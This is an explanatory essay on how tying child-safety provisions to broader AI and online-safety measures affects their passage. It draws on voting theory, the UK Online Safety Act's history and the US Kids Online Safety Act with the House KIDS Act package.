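# How bundling child safety provisions shapes the fate of AI legislation

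## What bundling means and how it can change a vote

Bundling means putting child-protection measures and other rules into one bill, or one political deal, so that they pass or fail together. A stand-alone bill covers one subject and gets its own vote. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006) traces complaints about bundling back to Rome, which in 98 BC banned laws made up of unrelated provisions.

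Bills on young people's safety online have drawn support from both US parties, as Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) noted. General rules for artificial intelligence (AI) developers, and proposals to stop US states from writing such rules, divide legislators far more. A legislator with a divisive AI measure therefore has a reason to tie it to a children's bill. But this may not help, because the children's bill can then lose supporters it already had.

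### Four forms of bundling

A package joins several bills into one text for a single vote. In late June 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a package of children's bills by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). It includes a revised Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), several other internet bills, study bills and reporting requirements, according to *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the package.

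Sponsors can also write a child-protection clause into a general AI bill, as they did in Utah. The bill's main purpose is to set wider AI rules, and the clause gives hesitant legislators a reason to vote for them.

An exemption keeps a wider measure from affecting child-safety laws. In 2025, senators negotiated one for a proposed moratorium on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years. They meant it to answer the objection that the moratorium would remove protections children already had, and it added no new ones.

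In a trade, one side accepts a children's bill in exchange for something else. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. The two parts of a trade can be in separate bills, but the parties usually want them in the same one, for reasons discussed below.

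### The legal terms

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. How much it displaces depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a federal law required chatbot companies to remind children every hour that they are talking to software. California could require a reminder every half hour if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Preemption is an issue even in bills that deal only with children. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) described revisions to the House package that were meant to address Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws.

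A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to users. Unlike a list of required features, it leaves the company to decide what is reasonable, and a regulator or court may later disagree. Supporters like the duty because it covers product designs that legislators have not yet thought of. Critics worry that cautious companies will remove lawful speech. The House left the duty out of its package, and Stanciuc reported that senators consider it essential.

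Age verification means checking a user's age with documents, face estimates or other data before giving access. A website cannot identify children without also checking adults, so every user bears the burden and the risk of a data leak. This makes age verification awkward to include in a bundle. Some legislators want fewer state AI laws because they distrust regulation in general, and a federal identity check for the internet is unlikely to appeal to them.

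### How a bill becomes law

In the US Congress, a bill normally goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether it moves forward. In the House, the majority's leaders choose which bills reach the floor, and a Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer. The Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on most bills. Budget reconciliation bills are exempt from that threshold, but Senate rules bar them from including provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it. The same-text requirement was an immediate obstacle for the House package. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) pointed to a competing measure in the Senate.

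State legislatures work in much the same way, with a governor in place of the president and, in many states, a session of only a few months. Unlike the president, most governors can strike single items out of a bill. Gilbert counts 43 with this power, but in 42 of those states it applies only to spending bills. In nearly every state, then, a governor who likes the child-safety provisions of an AI bill but dislikes the rest must sign or veto the whole bill.

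In the UK, the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so ministers decide most of what a bill contains. A bill passes through the Commons and the House of Lords, which exchange amendments until they agree, and the monarch's assent is a formality. The important bargaining tends to happen within the governing party and with the Lords, and a minister can drop a troublesome clause to save the rest of the bill.

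### The arithmetic of a joint vote

Suppose a legislature has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes to pass. Seventy members favour a children's bill, and 45 favour limits on state AI law. If the two are voted on separately, the children's bill passes and the limits fail, six votes short.

Suppose someone combines the limits and the children's bill into one text. If all 45 supporters of the limits vote for it, it needs 6 more votes. If 10 of them leave because they reject the children's bill's age verification requirement, it needs 16 more. Those votes have to come mainly from members who want the children's bill but not the limits. The table shows how many such members there are, under the simplest assumption about who wants what.

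| Members who want | If all 45 stay | If 10 of the 45 leave |
|---|---|---|
| both measures | 45 | 35 |
| only the children's bill | 25 | 35 |
| only the limits on state AI law | 0 | 10 |
| neither | 30 | 20 |
| Converts needed | 6 of 25 | 16 of 35 |

So once ten members leave, supporters of the joint text have to persuade nearly half of this group instead of about a quarter. The 70 votes for the children's bill do not automatically carry over to the joint text.

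A numerical example from Gilbert helps explain why a member of this group might convert. The member values a popular measure at 5 and an unwelcome one at −4, so the two together are worth 1, compared with 0 for the status quo. Offered the pair or nothing, the member takes the pair. But if the children's bill can have its own vote, it passes with 70 votes and the member gets the full 5, so there is no reason to accept the pair. When it is uncertain whether the children's bill would later pass alone, rejecting the joint text is worth 5 times the chance that it would. A member with these values should therefore accept the joint text only when that chance is below one in five.

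Bundling wins converts, then, only if someone can keep the children's bill from getting its own vote, or make such a vote look very unlikely. Political scientists call this power agenda control. Committee chairs, party leaders and, in Britain, ministers have it. They must also be able to stop members from using floor amendments to cut the part they dislike from the joint text. In the U.S. House, a closed rule does this by forbidding amendments.

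The threat to withhold a children's bill has to be believable, and often it is not. In Gilbert's example, the committee members who add the unwelcome measure also like the popular one and would have sent it to the floor anyway. A colleague who knew that and had time to wait would reject the bundle and expect the committee to send the popular measure alone. The threat works because legislators are rushed and poorly informed. Gilbert cites a finding that it is not unusual for state legislatures to give final approval to 30 to 40 per cent of a session's bills in its last week, when nobody has time to send a bill back.

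### Vote trading

While agenda control forces members to choose, vote trading, or logrolling, gives them something they want in return for their votes. In Gilbert's basic case, three proposals each have the support of a different fifth of the legislature. Each would lose alone, but together they pass with 60 per cent. The same members could trade votes across separate bills, but then the first group to get its bill might break its promise, or the second bill might never come to a vote. Traders prefer a single text because it removes that risk.

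In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) make the case for vote trading. Ordinary voting gives a passionate opponent and a nearly indifferent supporter the same weight, whereas a trade lets each give up what matters less to them. Buchanan and Tullock add that trading changes the result only where the minority feels more strongly than the majority. In the voting example, the 45 must care enough about limiting state AI law to offer six others something they want in return for their votes. A children's bill can serve as that offer only if it would otherwise be blocked, for example by a hostile chair or a Senate minority that refuses to end debate, and the 45 can help remove the obstacle.

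Buchanan and Tullock also recognized that vote trading can lead to overspending. In their example, the 100 farmers in a township vote on road repairs. Four or five farmers live along each road, and all 100 share the bill. If they vote on each repair separately, none passes. If they trade votes, each farmer gathers 51 votes for the nearest road and ignores what the other 49 pay, so the township spends too much on every road.

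*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that a series of trades can leave everyone worse off even when each trade benefits both parties to it. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reworks the example with three legislators and six bills. Without trading, all six bills pass and each legislator gains 2 points. Then two legislators swap votes. Each votes against a bill worth 2 points to her in exchange for the other's vote against a bill that would lose her 4. Both rise to 4 points, and the third falls to −4. The third then makes similar swaps with each of the others, until all six bills have failed and everyone is at 0. Everyone ends up worse off because each swap harms the legislator left out of it. When Congress trades a children's bill for limits on state AI law, those left out include the state legislatures whose statutes would lapse and the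 adults who would have to prove their age.

Bundles can also grow too large. In their review, Casella and Macé describe an example from Câmara and Eguia in which each of three voters gains 3 from a different bill and loses 2 from each of the others. A bundle of two bills passes because two voters each gain 1 overall. If the third bill is added, all three voters lose 1, so the bundle fails unanimously. Casella and Macé also cite a point by Kadane that is particularly relevant to children's bills. Proposals that each have a majority, but also a sufficiently strong opponent, are easier to pass one by one than as a bundle.

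### Must-pass bills

Legislators can pass a measure that might fail on its own by attaching it to a must-pass bill, one that they feel bound to enact, such as the annual defence bill. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* compares these bills to the last train out of the station. Krutz (2001), in *Hitching a Ride*, the fullest study of the practice, describes them as a nucleus with wide support and a set of attachments that few members examine. In one of his cases, funding for international development banks had failed repeatedly in Congress but became law after leaders put it into a budget bill in the early 1980s.

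Krutz followed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994 and found that 16 per cent ended up inside an omnibus bill, a very large text covering many policy areas. The budget rules and the parties have changed since, but Congress still bundles bills this way. Reynolds and Hanson (2023) use non-spending measures inside omnibus spending bills as their test case for how Congress now legislates. Krutz also found that leaders were much less likely to attach prominent bills, which he attributes to fear of retaliation from members and the president, who want a proper say on large questions. AI preemption, a ban on state AI laws, is a prominent measure, so this finding ought to discourage anyone who hopes to pass it inside an omnibus bill.

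### Single-subject rules

No rule limits an act of Congress to one subject, but most state constitutions have such a rule for bills. CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a ‘single subject’ rule* (2024) counts 43 states with some version, and Gilbert notes that in Arkansas and Mississippi it covers only spending bills. Nebraska's wording is typical: "No bill shall contain more than one subject". The bill's title must also express that subject clearly.

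In *The Single-Subject Rule*, Briffault finds that courts and commentators have no clear and consistent definition of a subject, and that state courts have rejected most challenges under the rule. A bill that covers both chatbots for children and safety plans for AI developers could count as having one subject, "artificial intelligence", if a judge accepts a subject that broad. The rule probably affects how sponsors title and frame a bundle more than whether they write one.

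Gilbert thinks the rule should target riders rather than logrolls. In his account, a logroll leaves a majority of legislators better off, because they agreed to it. A rider is an unpopular measure that someone with procedural power attaches to a popular bill, and it leaves a majority worse off than the popular bill alone would have. He wants courts to ask whether each part of a law could have won a majority by itself, assuming legislators kept their promises to one another, and to strike down the law if any part could not. He concedes that judges would have to guess at legislators' preferences. He also argues, more persuasively, that splitting a bargain into separate bills can hide it, since voters then see their representative oppose something they like and never learn what she got for it.

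### The problem of inference

Nobody can see how a bundled bill would have fared on its own. Sponsors also don't choose bills to bundle at random. Krutz found that opposition within Congress raised a bill's chance of ending up in an omnibus by as much as 30 percentage points, and opposition from the president raised it by as much as 39. Nearly all the omnibus bills he identified became law, while most ordinary bills fail. But leaders build omnibus bills around something they already expect to pass, so this gap doesn't show that bundling helped.

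The two habits distort a simple count in opposite directions. If sponsors mostly bundle measures in trouble, many bundles will fail for reasons unrelated to bundling, but if they start from a popular children's bill, many will pass that would have passed anyway. A handful of AI bills is too few to estimate well how far these distortions offset each other.

Better evidence comes from following one measure in and out of a bundle, or from members who say why they changed sides. Even then, something else has usually changed too. On 5 August 2026, a Senate committee approved its own version of KOSA (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). It was one of four children's proposals the committee advanced that day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, whereas the House had a single package. A difference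 in how the bills fared could come from their contents as easily as from the packaging, because the two chambers disagreed over the duty of care and several senators had called the House package "toothless".

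## The UK Online Safety Act and the duties that were dropped

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the UK's main law on harmful material on social media, search engines and other services that carry users' content. The government's bill covered illegal content, children's safety, legal material that may harm adults, and child abuse in private messages. In late 2022, with the bill partway through Parliament, ministers removed the duties on legal material harmful to adults and kept the rest. This makes the bill a useful case for studying which measures a legislature will pass when they are bundled with child protection.

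### From White Paper to bill

The Act began with the *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019, which set out the law the government meant to propose. Jeremy Wright, then the minister responsible, recalled the decision at a House of Lords hearing, transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). He had a choice between a list of dos and don'ts for platforms and a general duty of care, the kind of duty that now divides the US House and Senate. He chose the duty because a list would go out of date almost as soon as officials had finished it.

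The online harms plan soon absorbed an earlier child safety measure. In 2017 Parliament had passed a law requiring commercial pornography sites to check users' ages. Ministers abandoned the requirement in October 2019, before it took effect, and said the plan would achieve the same aim. The age checks then had to wait for a much larger bill and became compulsory only in July 2025.

By December 2020 the government had decided to make popular platforms deal with legal as well as illegal harms. All platforms would have a duty of care towards children, according to a government announcement that the Conservative MP Nigel Huddleston republished. A draft bill followed in May 2021, and a joint committee of MPs and peers examined it. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, supported the bill but disliked the phrase "legal but harmful". In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety Bill*, he argued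 that the duties should rest on existing criminal offences, with Parliament deciding on any additions.

The bill still kept growing. The House of Commons Library's *Regulating online harms* (2022) lists changes ministers announced in February and March 2022 on pornography, online abuse, paid-for adverts and communications offences. They introduced the bill in March. The table shows what happened to its four main parts between then and the final Act.

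| Part | Bill of March 2022 | Act of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Services must reduce the risk of it and remove it | Kept, with more offences |
| Children | Services that children are likely to use must protect them from harmful material, even if it is legal | Kept and strengthened |
| Legal material harmful to adults | The largest platforms must assess the risks and state how they treat it | Removed; the largest platforms must offer filtering tools and enforce their own terms |
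| Private messages | The regulator may order a service to scan for child abuse material | Kept, with an expert report required first |

The regulator is Ofcom, which already oversaw broadcasting and telecoms. The illegal content duties cover much more than child safety. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) lists terrorism, immigration, drugs and weapons offences among those that companies must act against proactively.

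### Why ministers removed the adult duties

Critics of the adult duties feared that platforms would delete lawful posts. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation that had worked on the duty of care, called the belief that the bill required such deletions "completely unfounded". In a press release of 28 November 2022, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, UK ministers said that companies might remove legitimate posts to avoid penalties. Carnegie UK and the ministers could both be right, since a company that fears a fine of up to 10 per cent of its turnover may delete more than the law requires. But the risk was probably smaller than many critics suggested, because the duty was mainly to have a clear policy and apply it.

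Some Conservatives also worried about who would define harm. In July 2022 nine senior Conservatives wrote to Nadine Dorries, then the minister in charge, demanding that she remove the provisions. Slaughter and May's *UK government scraps controversial proposals to tackle legal but harmful content* reports their warning that a future government, possibly a Labour one, could use the bill to restrict free speech. These critics belonged to the governing party, whose votes ministers needed most.

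The bill had also stalled. Its report stage, when the whole House of Commons considers amendments, began in July 2022 and did not resume until 5 December. The Conservatives changed prime minister twice in between. Michelle Donelan, who took over the bill in September, called the adult duties an "anchor" holding it back, according to LBC's *Government accused of ‘watering down’ Online Safety Bill* (2022).

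During the same months, the case for the children's duties became stronger. Molly Russell was 14 when she took her own life in 2017, after seeing large amounts of self-harm material on Instagram and Pinterest. On 30 September 2022 a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The finding gave ministers a documented example of the harm the bill was meant to prevent. Most of the material was legal, so a bill limited to illegal content would have missed much of it.

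Ministers dropped the adult duties despite the inquest. They proposed a new crime of encouraging self-harm, which would bring some of the same material under the illegal content duties for users of every age. Molly's father, Ian Russell, who had campaigned for the bill, still objected. LBC quotes him as unable to see the removal of a whole clause "as anything other than a watering down".

Donelan replaced the dropped duties with a "triple shield" for adults. Platforms would have to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service, and give users tools to avoid certain legal material, such as posts that glorify eating disorders. Ministers also dropped a proposed offence of sending messages intended to cause serious distress. To protect children, they added duties for platforms to publish risk assessments and explain how they enforce their age limits.

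Ministers focused mainly on children when they presented these changes. In *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, Donelan (2022) called young people's safety the bill's "key objective, above everything else". The November press release cited an Ipsos poll of 1,032 people in which 83 per cent thought social media companies should have a duty to protect children. All the poll results it quoted concerned children, so they don't measure support for removing the adult duties.

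The cut pleased at least some of the backbenchers it was aimed at. In *2022 Speech on the Online Safety Bill*, the Conservative MP Afriyie (2022) welcomed the bill's "new shape and focus" and its attention to children. The speech does not prove that the cut won votes, because Afriyie did not threaten to oppose the earlier version.

Labour and the Scottish National Party wanted the wider bill. On 5 December ministers asked the Commons to send the affected clauses back to a committee, because the changes were outside the scope of the report stage. Lucy Powell, for Labour, replied that the consensus behind the bill had never been "just about protecting children online" and that the changes would take it backwards. The Commons approved the motion by 314 votes to 216, as Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (Programme) (No. 4)* (2022) records. The vote was on procedure, so it only roughly indicates opinion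 on the duties.

But Labour did not try to stop the narrower bill. Powell said it was better to have a regulator with "some powers than to have nothing at all", and ending up with nothing was a real possibility. Rowe (2022), in *The return of the UK's Online Safety Bill*, explains that Parliament could not carry the bill over into another session, so it would have to pass the bill before the current one ended or start again. Labour faced the choice in Gilbert's example, where a member accepts a disappointing text because no better one is likely to get a vote. Ministers could drop the adult duties at little risk because the people who wanted them were also the least willing to see the bill die.

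Free-speech objections continued after the change. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of privacy groups, pointed out in *UK's Online Safety Bill heralds a trio of surveillance* that the legal but harmful category still applied to children. Platforms would need age verification to apply it. Adults would therefore face age checks before reading some of the material that the dropped duty might have affected.

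### The revolt over managers' liability

In January 2023 Conservative backbenchers rebelled again, this time to make the bill tougher. Nearly 50 of them, led by Miriam Cates and Bill Cash, backed an amendment under which senior managers could go to prison for up to two years if their companies failed in their duties to children. With Labour's support they had enough votes to defeat the government.

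Ministers had wanted to limit managers' criminal liability to cases such as withholding information from Ofcom. They gave way before the vote and promised their own amendment in the Lords. The final law is narrower than the rebels wanted. A manager risks prosecution if the company ignores an Ofcom order about certain child safety duties, but not for the original failure to protect children.

Within about six months, pressure from the same parliamentary party led to the removal of the adult duties and stronger penalties for breaching the children's duties. Nobody organised a comparable revolt to save the adult duties, although Labour had the votes to help one succeed.

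### The dispute over encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. This protects private conversations but also hides the exchange of child abuse images. Clause 122 of the bill let Ofcom order a service to use "accredited technology" to find such images, including in private messages. Because the company carrying an encrypted message cannot read it, the most discussed method was client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks content before it is encrypted.

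WhatsApp, Signal and other services warned that they would leave the UK if the law forced them to weaken encryption. The Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, hosted a meeting in Parliament where Amnesty International, Liberty, Big Brother Watch and Article 19 were among the groups that spoke against the power, according to its *Omnishambles over encrypted messages continues*. The organisation noted that large technology companies and civil society seldom agree so fully.

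Ministers made one change to the text in July 2023, requiring Ofcom to obtain a report from a "skilled person", meaning an independent expert, before issuing an order. A Labour amendment would have added oversight by a judge. The Open Rights Group's *Disappointment as peers fail to protect privacy on encrypted chats* says the amendment had enough support to pass in the Lords, but Labour never asked for a vote. Labour's spokesman, Lord Stevenson, described the balance as one of the hardest in the bill.

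The final concession was only a statement by the minister, Lord Parkinson, who told the Lords on 6 September 2023 that Ofcom could issue an order only "where technically feasible" and only for technology accredited as accurate enough. If no suitable technology existed, Ofcom could not use the clause. Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) records that Lord Moylan, a Conservative critic, objected that the clause itself contained no test of technical feasibility, and that Parkinson answered by pointing to the clause's requirements on accuracy and privacy.

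Ministers then denied that anything had changed. "We haven't changed the bill at all," Donelan said in a radio interview, adding that government-funded research had shown the technology to be feasible. But the academics who evaluated that research found that the tools could not guarantee that users' messages would stay confidential, and one of the academics, Awais Rashid, said the technology was "not fit as a solution".

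The messaging companies differed over how much they had won. In Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, calls the statement a win and "much better than nothing", while Andy Yen of the encrypted email service Proton complains that it left the government to define what is feasible. Whittaker's view has held up better so far. Ofcom did not publish guidance on how it would use the power until May 2026. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom said in November 2026 that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". Ofcom's new rules for encrypted chats rely on outward signs, such as a group's name, picture or description. Scanning inside encrypted messages remains possible in principle, but Ofcom has ruled out the most obvious method, which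 is to scan them on the user's device.

### Whether child protection carried the wider bill

A broad coalition supported the children's duties. At the end of the Lords debates, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who had led much of the work on them, thanked the bereaved parents and charities including the NSPCC, Barnardo's and 5Rights. Moylan called those who had argued for privacy and free speech a "small minority". The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023.

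This coalition arguably carried a much larger law into force, since the Act covers fraud, terrorism, drug sales and the tools that platforms offer adults, none of which a children's bill would need. It could also be said that the wider bill shrank to its child-protection core once it met resistance. Both readings are partly right, and the differences between the Act's parts matter more than its overall size.

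The illegal content duties are weak evidence for the first interpretation. They cover things that were already crimes, and few in Parliament opposed them in principle, so they might well have passed in a bill that never mentioned children. They are also the main problem for the second interpretation, because an Act that requires platforms to act against immigration offences has not shrunk to protecting children.

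The adult duties were in the same bill as the children's duties for most of 2022, but this gave them no lasting protection. Ministers could cut them without changing the safeguards for children, and Donelan told MPs that the two sets of changes were "completely separate". This separation meant that nobody could accuse critics of the adult duties of opposing child safety.

The power over private messages fits the first reading best. It faced threats from companies with millions of British users, united opposition from privacy groups and doubts from the government's own researchers, but it survived with one procedural safeguard. Its main purpose was to find child abuse material, so ministers could not drop it and still say that they had kept every protection for children. Bundling seems to have helped contested measures that were themselves about children much more than those that were merely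 in the same bill.

This comparison is limited because the adult duties divided the governing party in a year when it was choosing leaders, whereas most of the pressure over encryption came from outside Parliament. Equally strong Conservative opposition to the scanning power might have defeated it too. A government with a Commons majority can also amend a bundled bill whenever it likes, so the British case is a poor guide to legislatures where rival factions must agree on every clause.

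### The law in force

The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and the children's duties on 25 July 2025. From July, sites with pornography and platforms with some other harmful material had to verify users' ages, as the UK government's *What's changing for children on social media from 25 July 2025* explains. These checks were many adults' first direct experience of the Act.

A petition to Parliament to repeal the Online Safety Act gathered more than 500,000 signatures, on the grounds that the law was too broad and covered hobby forums that lacked the means to comply. The complaint was therefore partly about the reach of the wider law, not just about protecting children.

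The political response immediately focused on children. When Reform UK, a right-wing party, promised to repeal the Act, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the party's leader, Nigel Farage, was on the side of people like Jimmy Savile, a television presenter whom police identified after his death as a prolific sex offender. Kyle also wrote that people who wanted to overturn the Act were "on the side of predators". The government said it had no plans to repeal the Act.

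Bundling helped the government here after the law had passed, because the whole Act's association with children could be invoked, as in this remark, against critics who also objected to other parts of it. A person could support age limits on pornography and still oppose the burdens on small forums or the scanning power, but that distinction was hard to defend when calling for outright repeal.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its fines have often been far smaller. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, and in December it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million over age checks. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced fines against a pornography provider of £700,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer an information request. The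 site then introduced checks. Later that month Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, which runs Pornhub.

Fines are a poor measure of whether children are safer. At the November 2026 hearing, the committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties took effect. Wright answered that the harms were multiplying, so unchanged exposure did not necessarily mean the Act had failed. That is possible but would be hard to disprove, and Wright admitted to "a sense of parental responsibility" for the Act.

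Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped to devise the duty of care, told the committee that she had assumed Ofcom would use the general duty to tackle the design of services. Instead, Ofcom's codes concentrated on takedown systems and age verification, which the Act mentions explicitly. If Woods is right, a broad duty can narrow after it becomes law because a cautious regulator enforces the parts that Parliament spelled out.

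Dissatisfaction with the Online Safety Act is now widespread. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) describes supporters who think Ofcom is too timid and critics who object to age checks, over-removal of content and the effect on small forums. Smith, a lawyer who has followed the Act for years, also attributes the Act's slow start to its structure, which required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents.

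### Chatbots and the missing AI bill

Parliament designed the Act around search engines and services where users share content with one another, so it covers a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets people share what it produces. A chatbot that only generates its own answers in a private conversation can fall outside the Act, even if the risk to a child is the same.

The gap became a political problem in early 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children on the social network X for weeks. Ofcom investigated X but could not investigate the stand-alone Grok service in the same way. In February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close the gap through the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament.

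That bill was itself a bundle, covering protests, retail crime and antisocial behaviour as well as child sexual abuse, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. The government's amendment let ministers extend the illegal content duties to chatbots by regulation. Ministers took further powers through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes as preparing the way for a possible ban on children's access to social media. The government has since decided to ban under-16s from social media.

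Kidron's amendments to the crime bill would have made it a criminal offence to supply a chatbot that produced certain harmful content or that its maker had not properly assessed for risk. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) counted 31 organisations and individuals in support. Kidron complained that the government's "very broad power is not matched by substance", and the Lords approved her approach on 18 March 2026.

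The government asked the Commons to reject Kidron's text. Sarah Jones, the Home Office minister, argued in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that regulation was more proportionate than criminal law and would reach companies abroad, and that Kidron's text would miss some image generators and AI toys. The Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage replied that no other industry waits for the crash before it considers safety, and that the government's plan dealt only with illegal content, although addictive and manipulative design had figured in children's suicides.

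In 2022, Jones was in opposition and criticised Donelan for removing duties on legal material, arguing that Holocaust denial would stay online. Later, as a minister, Jones defended a chatbot power limited to illegal content. Ministers offered Kidron's supporters a progress report by the end of the year, and the bill became law on 29 April 2026.

The crime bill took the chatbot power from announcement to statute in about ten weeks but left nearly all the detail for later. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on which AI services to cover and what to require of them. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The gap that Grok exposed remains open until then.

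A general AI bill has moved even more slowly. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The chatbot power probably moved faster because the Grok images were recent, the proposal was narrow, and it could be added to a large crime bill. Ministers did not use the popularity of those measures to impose wider duties on AI developers. Once the new regulations take effect, a company could face a heavy fine over illegal images from its chatbot, but the UK will still have no general law on how the company tests the underlying model.

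## The Kids Online Safety Act and the House package of children's bills

British ministers could cut a disputed clause and rely on a Commons majority to pass the rest. Nobody in Congress has that power over both chambers, which is one reason KOSA is still not law. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced it in February 2022, and about 75 of the 100 senators have since co-sponsored it. Legislators have moved it both in packages and on its own, so its history is better evidence than most of what bundling changes.

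### What KOSA requires

KOSA protects users under 17. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) lists social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming among the services the bill covers.

The Kids Online Safety Act's central clause is the duty of care. In the version introduced in May 2025, a platform must use reasonable care to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors when it designs a feature. These include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, severe harassment, sexual exploitation and drug sales. Depression and anxiety count only if a clinician could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use. The duty covers only harms that are reasonably foreseeable and that the feature contributes to. A platform doesn't have to stop a teenager from deliberately searching for something.

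The other, more specific clauses require platforms to start minors' accounts on the most protective settings. Platforms must let minors limit who contacts them, switch off features such as autoplay and opt out of personalised recommendations, and must give parents tools to limit time and spending. They must also answer reports of harm by a deadline, and the largest platforms must publish audited reports every year.

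These duties apply when a platform knows that a user is a minor, or when the circumstances fairly imply that it knows. KOSA states that it does not require age verification. But a company liable for its treatment of minors has a strong reason to identify them, so the disclaimer may have little practical effect.

### How the duty of care changed

The 2022 version was much broader. It would have required platforms to act in minors' best interests, and it covered an open-ended list of harms, from the material on a platform as well as from its design. State attorneys general could have sued to enforce all of it. In November 2022, more than 90 LGBTQ, civil-liberties and other groups asked Congress not to pass the bill. They feared that a conservative attorney general would claim that posts about being gay or transgender made children depressed, and that platforms would delete such posts to avoid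 a lawsuit.

The sponsors narrowed the duty over the next two years. In 2023 they replaced the open-ended list with named disorders and other specific harms. In February 2024 they limited the duty to design features and left its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), while state attorneys general kept the power to enforce the other clauses. Leading LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition, according to Feiner's *Kids Online Safety Act gains enough supporters to pass the Senate*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) remained opposed. In December 2024 the sponsors added the current limits on depression and anxiety, and a ban on enforcing the duty based on the viewpoints users express.

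Blumenthal's main defence was that the bill regulates products. When Senator Rand Paul called it censorship in 2024, Blumenthal compared it to requiring seat belts in an unsafe car, according to Feiner's *Congress moves forward on kids online safety*. The comparison works well for endless scrolling or night-time notifications, which can keep a child awake whatever the posts are about, but less well for eating disorders. A recommendation system contributes to those mainly through the content it recommends, and a cautious company could still reduce its risk by removing posts. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was still objecting in August 2026 that the bill would let the government treat protected speech as dangerous to minors. The amendments made that outcome less likely, but I doubt any wording could rule it out while the duty covers mental health.

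### The 2024 package

In July 2024 the Senate combined KOSA with COPPA 2.0, an update of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The 1998 law protects the personal data of children under 13. COPPA 2.0 would extend that protection to everyone under 17 and ban advertising targeted at them. The package passed 91–3, with Paul, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden voting against.

House leaders never gave the bill a floor vote. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported its purpose but that Congress had to avoid regulating speech too broadly. Some Republicans also worried that officials could use the duty of care against conservative or anti-abortion groups. A House committee approved a rewritten KOSA that September, but the leaders didn't take that up either, and both bills expired in January 2025. *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024) describes a campaigning parent on a 14th trip to Congress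 that December.

The package did no harm in the Senate, where both bills were popular. In the House it tied a privacy bill, COPPA 2.0, to a dispute about speech, but the link to KOSA was not the privacy bill's only problem. The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 alone, unanimously, on 5 March 2026, and by June it had stalled in the House again, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026).

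### The House writes its own package

KOSA returned to the Senate in May 2025 and went more than a year without a committee vote. Axios (2025) reported in July 2025 that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was still committed to the bill despite a falling-out with Blackburn.

The House, meanwhile, started over with a larger set of bills. In December 2025 its Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on 19 of them, including a revised KOSA, according to *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress* (Sieff, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757). It included new parental controls for online games, private messages and AI chatbots.

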